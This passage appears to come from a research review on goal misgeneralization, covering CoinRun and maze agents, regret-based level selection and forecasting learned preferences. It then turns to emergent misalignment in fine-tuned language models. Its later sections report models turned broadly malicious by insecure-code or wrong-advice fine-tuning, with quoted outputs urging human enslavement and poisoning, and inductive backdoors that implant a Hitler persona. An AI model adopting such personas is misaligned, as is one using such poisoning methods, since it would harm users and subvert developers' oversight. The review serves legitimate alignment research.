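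They noticed a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which erased the line in about half of the levels but the gem in only a fifth. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent that has no preference between them and heads for whichever it can see would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The missing lines therefore explain only part of the 89%.

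To remove the flaw, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze with no dead ends and drew the objects in pure colors that remained visible. A training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so any loss of skill was easy to see. An agent accidentally steps on the object it doesn't prefer about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of games counts as a full preference.

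They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents chose the gem, as in the original experiment. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A preference for color over shape cannot explain this change, because neither the red line nor the green line is yellow.

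The explanation lies in how a computer stores color. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by reading either channel alone, and nothing in training favors one over the other. On a black background, this choice determines what the agent can see at test:

| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
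|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Line and gem | Gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem only | Line and gem |
| Red line, green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that reads only the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green and the gem is yellow, the agent sees both and can choose by shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they read both channels. Agents that favored the green line over the red one also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the other.

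So something besides the channel must also matter. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. A red line on a black background is visible in only one channel, so agents trained to reach it could only use that channel to detect it. Yet when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which remains unexplained.

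Most agents do choose a yellow gem over a red line, as originally observed, but this does not show a general preference for color. The outcome depends on which colors the experimenters compared, how the computer encodes them, and the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their small mazes may be too uniform for an agent to learn the concept of color or shape, so agents trained in richer environments might have a real preference for one or the other.

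To look for rare behavior, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects in 1,000 levels per pair. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its full skill. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were visible in only a single channel.

One such outlier among 512 cases suggests a rate of about 1 in 500. This estimate is rough because a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90, and because the researchers found it by searching a large set of results for oddities. If a behavior does occur in 1 in 500 runs, a developer who retrained a system 100 times would still miss it about 82% of the time.

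### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few training levels separate the intended goal from the proxy, training could use those levels more often. The developer may not know which levels they are, or even what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find them by measuring regret, the amount by which an agent's expected return on a level falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

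Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$ under the intended reward. Ordinary training may accept an agent that pursues the proxy if the goals separate in only a few levels, because its average return stays close to the optimum. But if it earns 0 on those levels when it could have earned 1, its regret there is 1, the highest possible. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad,

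$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mixture of the available levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, for any mixture of these levels. This follows because a policy that can see the whole level can play every level optimally, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of the level.

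Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training agents on the levels where they earned least. In most runs, about 80% of the selected levels were mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents did not learn to play even the ordinary levels well. These unsolvable levels have no regret, because no policy could do better on them.

In practice, a program called the adversary selects the levels. The simpler version, prioritized level replay, draws levels from the training distribution and keeps the ones with the highest estimated regret so the agent can practice on them again. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes similar levels by editing the ones it has kept. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with domain randomization, the standard method, which draws levels in fixed proportions. They used three small grid games similar to those of Langosco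 and colleagues, and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained by domain randomization pursued the corner until about 10% of the levels had cheese elsewhere. Regret-based methods prevented this with 1% of such levels, and some of them with even less. When given exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of disambiguating levels.

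Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In a game where the goal was cheese and the proxy was a dish that usually held it, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps if the cheese was away from the dish in 1 level in 1,000. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

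Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used the dish game to vary salience. The dish and the cheese differ only in how the agent's input represents them. The input normally contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced this to one copy each, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few separating levels. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A linear model would respond similarly, because gradient descent from zero makes six copies of a feature contribute 6/7 of the prediction and a single, equally predictive feature contribute 1/7. These agents are nonlinear networks, so the resemblance supports the linear account only by analogy.

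The method's weakest point is estimating regret. In small mazes, an algorithm can compute the best possible return exactly. Elsewhere, the adversary must use a substitute, such as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there and the adversary selected too few of the levels that mattered. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

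Minimax-regret training also needs levels that separate the goals. When no training level did so, prioritized level replay had nothing to amplify. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese. A developer therefore has to let the relevant feature vary, but does not have to know the proxy. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers may well misspecify it there.

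When no available levels distinguish the possible goals, an agent might ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. An agent may show no sign of uncertainty while it skillfully runs past the coin.

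### How often training is ambiguous

These experiments show that ambiguity is enough to cause the failure. The CoinRun agents were skilled and had trained on varied levels with a correct reward, but they still pursued the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed this, which is good evidence that the ambiguity was the cause. Which goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict that goal from the agent's training history.

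Experimenters built the ambiguity into most of these experiments, so the results cannot show how often ordinary training data are ambiguous in this way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own examples. They propose taking features that never varied in training, varying each one at test time, and counting how many of these changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained on standard Atari video games, which nobody had made ambiguous on purpose, on slightly altered versions, most of them easier than the originals. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle. Their performance drops if the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. The most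 robust of the standard agents lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 altered games, while human players improved on 13 of them.

Unintended regularities are evidently easy to find in ordinary training environments. But these numbers don't measure the rate of goal misgeneralization, since Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. A lower score could also reflect a loss of competence rather than a wrong goal. The Pong agent, for example, may still be trying to return the ball after losing the cue it used to locate it.

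### Whether these behaviors are goals

A skeptic could say that an agent that always moves right has a habit rather than a goal, because nobody has observed the planning and persistence that the word "goal" suggests. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement can settle such questions, because behavioral tests depend on how the researcher formalizes goals and agents, and studies of a network's internal states depend on how the researcher interprets them.

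Langosco and colleagues use a test that compares a goal-directed explanation of a path with a rule-following one. The test is open to criticism because, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), it rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", roughly the view that one can say only how well a goal-based description fits a system, not whether the system really has goals.

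The color study shows that the objection matters in practice. "Reach yellow things" described the agents' behavior well when the alternative was a red line, but it didn't predict what many of them did when the line was green. A goal that researchers infer from a single contrast may only describe the result of that contrast.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues and found evidence that it pursued both the cheese and the upper right corner. The agent had been trained with cheese in a region of five by five squares in that corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner, and it sometimes took each branch. Three distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner predicted its choice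 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. No single goal describes this agent, because what it pursues depends partly on how near the cheese is.

However, 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the location of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the location that activation represented, though this did not work for every location in the maze. The network therefore represents a target that helps steer the agent, which a fixed habit of moving up and right would not need.

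*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioral definition of intention for asking what an agent is trying to bring about without first deciding what its goals are. The paper discusses the CoinRun agents as an example. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its route when the coin moves, while an agent trained with coins only at the end does not. One can observe this difference without deciding whether to call it a difference in goals.

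The choice of word matters more when people draw conclusions about stronger systems. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The CoinRun experiments give no evidence that the agent would deceive anyone or resist correction to reach the end of the level.

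## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Experimenters learned what the CoinRun and maze agents were pursuing by testing them after training. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tried to predict this in advance. They trained 298 maze agents on one or two goals and measured what each agent pursued when it had a choice. They fitted a small mathematical model that forecasts these choices from a description of the training alone.

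### Twelve goals and 276 pairings

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which about a fifth of the cells are walls. The agent and a goal object start in random empty cells, and the agent has to reach the object. It receives a 128-by-128-pixel image of the maze and picks its moves using a 4.8-million-parameter convolutional network, a standard design for processing images.

The goal object was red, blue or black and was a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring, which made 12 possible goals. In one-stage training, an agent had one goal. In two-stage training, it learned one goal and then trained on a second, starting from the weights it had after the first stage. In some stages, the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

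An agent trained only on red crosses, without a distractor, does equally well whether it seeks red objects, crosses, or only objects that are both. To tell these possibilities apart, Brown and Young tested agents on pairs of objects. They added a fourth color, green, and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. For every agent and every pair, they recorded how often the agent reached the first object, the second object or neither, which produced about 82,000 results in all.

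### What the agents preferred

An agent's preferences can be predicted only if its choices in some pairings are related to its choices in others. To test this, Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's pairings to fit an Elo score, as in chess ratings, for each object. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent. A typical agent ignored most of the objects, but agents trained with more colors and shapes pursued more of them.

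Shape usually outweighed color. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black objects chose by shape. In the earlier mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, most agents had seemed to choose by color, so maze agents don't consistently favor either shape or color.

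Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents trained without distractors. When a feature appeared only in an agent's first goal, the feature's score was much higher than in otherwise matched agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

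When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal made the agent value that feature more, while the second goal's other feature gained little value. For example, an agent that learned to reach a different red shape before training on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. It could already reach the new goal by going to whatever was red, so it had little left to learn about crosses. This resembles gradient starvation. It is also similar to blocking in animal psychology, where an animal that has learned that food follows a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

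Swapping the two stages can therefore change the final preferences if the goals share a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

### Simulating the training with ten numbers

The forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten latent values, the same as the total number of colors and shapes. It then simulates how training would change those values.

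An object is described by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. If $w$ is the list of latent values, the agent's value for the object is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

The saliency matrix $S$ controls how readily the agent comes to value each feature. If $S$ is the identity matrix, the value of a red cross is the latent value for red plus the latent value for cross. Larger diagonal entries make a feature easier to learn. Off-diagonal entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, as also happened in the real agents.

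A logistic choice rule turns values into behavior. If a maze contains a single object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p=e^v/(1+e^v)$. If it contains objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training starts with all ten latent values equal. In each stage, it takes 100 small steps uphill on

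$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is now the probability of reaching that stage's goal. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest at $p=1/2$, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect. The latent values at the end of one stage are the starting values for the next.

Brown and Young fitted only 57 numbers to the observed choices: 55 entries of $S$, the constant $\tau$ and the common starting value. These numbers are the same for all 298 agents. To forecast a new agent's preferences, they then need only the list of its goals and distractors, in order.

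### Each stage moves the values to the nearest point on a hyperplane

The effect of a stage without a distractor follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1+\tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $1-\tau v$ under the choice rule. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $v$ is $p(1-p)$, and the gradient of $v$ with respect to $w$ is $S^\top\phi$. Multiplying the three gives

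$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^\top\phi.$$

The first two factors are ordinary numbers, so every step goes along the same direction, $S^\top\phi$. The movement stops when $v=1/\tau$. All the lists $w$ that satisfy this condition form a hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane in ten dimensions, and $S^\top\phi$ is perpendicular to it. A stage that runs to convergence therefore moves the latent values to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

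$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi.$$

If $S$ is the identity, only the goal's own color and shape change, and both change by the same amount.

Suppose that $S$ is the identity, all values start at zero and the target value $1/\tau$ is 2. An agent trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses:

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
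|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red crosses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After black crosses | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 1 because it is a cross. Training raises this to 2 by adding 0.5 each to the values of black and cross. Although the agent ends its training on black crosses, it still prefers the red cross, which it values at 2.5. Given both, it would go to the red cross 59% of the time, the black cross 36% and neither 5%. An agent trained only on black crosses would value the black cross at 2 and the red one at 1.

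The example reproduces the patterns seen in the real agents. Red keeps its value through the second stage, cross gains value, and black gets only half the value it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the order of the stages makes the agent prefer the black cross. With Brown and Young's fitted parameters instead of these round numbers, the formula gives about 2.05 for the red cross and 1.43 for the black one.

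### The link to linear regression

In a linear model, a weight keeps its starting value along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. No red objects appear in the second stage of the example, so training does not change red's value during that stage. Red starts the stage with whatever value the first stage left, not zero or a random number.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for linear models that learn several tasks in sequence. When many weight settings fit each task perfectly, gradient descent moves the weights from the solution of the previous task to the nearest solution of the new one. A stage of latent policy gradients without a distractor does exactly this for a task with a single training example, whose input is $S^\top\phi$ and whose label is $1/\tau$.

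Evron and colleagues study forgetting, which they measure by the error on earlier tasks after training on later ones. After a single pass through two tasks, forgetting can be worst when the tasks are at an intermediate angle, rather than nearly the same or perpendicular. Red crosses and black crosses share one of their two features, which puts them at 60 degrees if $S$ is the identity. The second stage therefore raised the value of the red cross from its target of 2 to 2.5. In regression, that shift is an error on the first task, while in the maze it is a stronger preference for a goal the agent no longer trains on. Two goals with no common feature are perpendicular, so learning one does not change the value of the other.

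Saliency also works like scale in a linear model. If $S$ is diagonal and the values start at zero, one stage of training divides the target value between color and shape in proportion to the squares of their diagonal entries. In the fitted model, which also has off-diagonal entries, the corresponding strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Training on red crosses therefore adds about twice as much value to cross as to red, while training on red diamonds adds slightly more to red than to diamond. The real agents trained on these two goals differed in the same way, although Brown and Young had used those agents' choices to fit the strengths.

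When a distractor is present, each step also lowers the value of the distractor's features, in proportion to how often the simulated agent would choose it. If the red cross had stayed in the maze as a distractor during the second stage of the example, the first step would have raised the value of black, lowered the value of red by nearly as much, and hardly changed the value of cross. The old goal would no longer be an open direction, because pursuing it would reduce the agent's reward. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels had a similar effect.

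### How accurate the forecasts were

Brown and Young scored forecasts by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and grows as the forecast probabilities move away from the observed ones. They compared their method with several variants. One ignored the order of the stages, and a memoryless one used only the last stage. Another had no off-diagonal entries in $S$, so training on one feature could not affect another. A fourth also lacked these entries but allowed interactions between pairs of features, such as a special value for red crosses.

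| Method | New training histories | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting to agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal $S$ | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

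For the first column of results, Brown and Young repeatedly fitted the method to three quarters of the agents and predicted the rest. The error was almost the same as the 0.151 they got when fitting all the agents, so the 57-parameter fit was not merely overfitting the data. When fitted to all the agents, the method identified the preferred object in 88% of the pairings with a clear preference. This fell to 79% when they left out the outcome "neither" and compared only the two objects.

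The other two columns give results for kinds of training that were not included in the fit. A developer would care most about the forecasts for two-stage agents, because they show whether experiments on separate stages can predict the result of combining the stages. The error rose to 0.185 but was still about half the error of assigning equal probabilities.

The memoryless variant did worst of the four in every test, so the first stage matters. The evidence that order matters is weaker. On new training histories, ignoring the order raised the error by 0.002, less than the standard error of about 0.003. In the example with red and black crosses, simulated training on both goals at once would give red and black ⅔ each and cross 4/3, and the agent would be indifferent between the two objects. When two goals share no feature and the matrix is the identity, training on both at once gives the same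 values as training in sequence, so ignoring the order is often harmless.

The gap was larger in the test on two-stage agents, 0.185 against 0.202. This comparison is cleaner because one-stage training has no order, so both versions should have started from the same fitted parameters, and the order-blind version could not adjust its parameters to compensate for ignoring order. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the differences between agents, and that their method may not yet capture the form of these effects.

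Brown and Young also fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices, which shows how low a forecast's error could get with a given kind of description. The lowest error is 0.125 if an object's value has to be the sum of a value for its color and one for its shape, and 0.092 if every object can have its own value. Adding separate values for color and shape therefore misses part of what the agents preferred. Consistent with this, including interactions between features lowered the error of the variant with a diagonal $S$.

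### Limits of the method

The ten simulated values provably move to the nearest point on a hyperplane, but the claim that real agents behave like them rests on a fit to data. The data come from one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages. Brown and Young expect other designs to have different saliencies.

They also trained each agent with only one random seed, though they argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed can change which object a maze agent prefers. So when an agent does not match the forecast, the experiment cannot show whether the method was wrong or the run was unusual.

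The method also needs a list of the relevant features. Brown and Young had designed the objects and knew that they differed only in color and shape. For the agents trained on yellow lines, a list containing "yellow" and "line" would have missed the color channels. Nobody has a comparable list for a large language model. Estimating the saliencies also required the recorded choices of hundreds of trained agents.

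Latent policy gradients also assume that the current values contain everything about the past that matters for later learning. The method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which makes the same assumption. Experiments contradict the assumption, because animals relearn a lost response in fewer trials than they needed to learn it the first time.

Earlier training can also affect how a language model responds to further training, even when its current behavior does not reveal the difference. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens (word pieces) of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, a version that had finished pretraining on web text and one that had finished on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then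 went through the same further training on preferred and rejected answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24 in the safety-text version.

The training method can also affect whether an earlier preference persists. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a language model on survey answers typical of Democrats, of Republicans, or of a mixture of the two. Further fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the resulting preference from every copy, but training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed the copies little. When the later training included reinforcement learning, some copies stayed unbalanced with every mixture that Liu and colleagues tried. The later data covered the same questions as the earlier data, so the rule for open directions does not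 explain why these preferences survived.

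## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Unlike the maze agents, which learned only from their mazes, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before a developer fine-tunes it. The new examples may cover only one kind of request. Suppose every example shows an assistant answering a request for computer code with code that contains a security flaw. A model that writes flawed code but otherwise behaves as before fits these examples perfectly, and so does a model that has become harmful to its users in general. The two differ only on requests unrelated to code, which the fine-tuning data don't include.

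A small linear model shows how a change could spread. Let the tendency to give harmful answers be $h=w_0+w_1ac$, where $c$ is 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others, and $a$ is the scale of the coding feature. If the examples demand $h=1$ on coding requests, they fix only the sum $w_0+aw_1$. Gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, and the tendency on all other requests rises to

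$$w_0=\frac{1}{1+a^2}.$$

That is 0.5 if $a=1$ and 0.1 if $a=3$. The change stays limited to coding requests only if the model learns the feature "this is a coding request" much more readily than the features all requests share. Nobody knows the counterpart of $a$ in a large language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the change spreads.

In these experiments, unlike in goal misgeneralization, the training signal itself is often bad. The open question is how far the learned fault extends beyond the training examples.

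### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered by accident that the fault can extend far beyond the training task. They reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure. They then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model wished for.

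According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. One answer recommended enslaving humans, and another suggested that a dissatisfied wife bake her husband muffins laced with antifreeze.

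A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misconduct, so coding examples alone do not produce it. Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure answers identical but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The Decoder reports that this model also showed no misconduct in testing, so the cause must lie in the combination of request and answer. Giving someone flawed code is helpful if they want to study flaws, but not if they expect working code.

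The insecure-code model refused to give a recipe for napalm, yet it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These results suggest that training on insecure code did more than remove the model's reluctance to do harm on request. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect, so insecure code was not essential.

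The size of the effect depends on the data and the model. The Decoder reports little misconduct after fine-tuning on 500 different examples and much more after 6,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, misbehaved less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when asked for code.

Other groups have reproduced the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in four model families. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces the result in GPT-4o, with the largest increase (23 percentage points) on a test of deception. However, it cites earlier work that found no effect of insecure code in one open model, Qwen3-32B.

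Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly malicious. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong advice. In models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, misconduct became visible once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

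### Harmless data with broad effects

Harmless training examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the 19th century" fit the training examples equally well. In the texts a language model learns from, old names occur mostly in old books, which may be why the model learned the broader rule so readily.

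In a second experiment, the training data was 90 facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and did not identify anyone on its own, but all of them matched Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Filtering the examples one at a time would not have removed any of them.

Fine-tuning on ordinary human writing can also cause some misconduct. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misconduct than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

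### Searching for a better-behaved model

If the training data don't determine how a model behaves more broadly, some other model should fit them equally well and behave better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues searched for one by fine-tuning Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which might lead training to different minima of the loss. Some schedules lowered the learning rate gradually, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

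For each pair of runs $A$ and $B$, Zhang and colleagues checked whether $A$ had both a lower training loss $L$ and a better conduct score $s$, on a scale from 0 to 100. They recorded the largest advantage of this kind:

$$\max\{\,s_A-s_B : L_A<L_B\,\}.$$

The advantage was 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions of the usual test but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more questions, so most of the apparent advantage was sampling noise. Runs that fitted the bad advice more closely generally behaved worse.

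Zhang and colleagues note that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima. All the runs started from the same model and used the same examples.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, obtained models that gave bad advice only on the trained subject by penalizing changes in behavior elsewhere. The training data was therefore compatible with both this narrow solution and the broad one, in which the model also behaves badly on other subjects, and an inductive bias favored the broad one. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more stable and achieved a lower loss for the same amount of change in the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes a related argument that the broad solution also has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. The preference for small changes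 resembles the preference for minimum-norm solutions in linear models, although no theorem extends that result to fine-tuned language models.

### Predicting which questions bring out misconduct

Misconduct varies by question. In a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on insecure code, average harmlessness ranged from 74 for one version of a question about making money quickly to almost 100 for one about boredom. They tested whether the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict these differences.

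Let $a_i$ be the activation for test question $i$, recorded before the model starts to answer. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 random directions $d_j$ and calculated

$$z_{ij}=(a_i\cdot d_j)^2,$$

the squared length of the activation's component along each direction. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts a question's score after fine-tuning from its 150 values of $z_{ij}$. On questions left out of the fit, it explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in scores. When they shuffled the scores, it explained none. Activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, predicted the scores about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model.

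A developer could not use this method before fine-tuning, because fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. The regression may also partly detect which questions lead to harmful answers from any badly behaved model, whatever its training data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* comes closer to a real forecast. It predicts malicious answers from the distance between a question and the average training prompt, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations in the original model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malicious answers. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the closer questions were not simply more provocative.

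The −0.73 figure overstates how well the method predicts a single answer, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the network layer where the relation was strongest. For the three advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which may have given the models more opportunity to answer maliciously. The insecure code dataset showed no such tendency, but distance still predicted misconduct there.

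A developer choosing training data would first want to know whether a dataset will cause any failures. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 test cases from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception. An AI system reads each dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model toward each failure. A simple regression combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

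Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it did not, the method assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test cases involved datasets and stronger models that were not used to fit the regression. Leading AI models that forecast the outcome from a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. The regression's predictions depended almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push toward any failure, rather than on how well the dataset matched the failure being predicted. This fits the observation that narrow data can cause broad changes. But Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions and tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples.

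### Overlap between training and test prompts

Why should closeness to the training data matter? Zhang and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning changes a model's response to a new prompt in a similar way when the prompt's activation overlaps with those of the training prompts. To measure the overlap, they took the average $\mu$ of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning and the first $k$ principal directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ along which these activations vary. The projection fraction of test prompt $i$ is

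$$p_i=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((a_i-\mu)\cdot v_j\big)\,v_j\big\rVert}{\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert}.$$

The value of $p_i$ is 1 if the prompt differs from the average only in ways that the training prompts also differ from one another, and 0 if it differs only in other ways. For example, if $a_i-\mu=(3,4)$ and the training prompts vary only along the first axis, $p_i$ is 3/5.

The second measure concerns the shift $x_i=a_i^{\text{post}}-a_i^{\text{pre}}$ that fine-tuning causes in a prompt's activation. Let $m$ be the average shift of the training prompts and $u_1,\dots,u_k$ the principal directions of their shifts. Zhang and colleagues used these to reconstruct each test prompt's shift,

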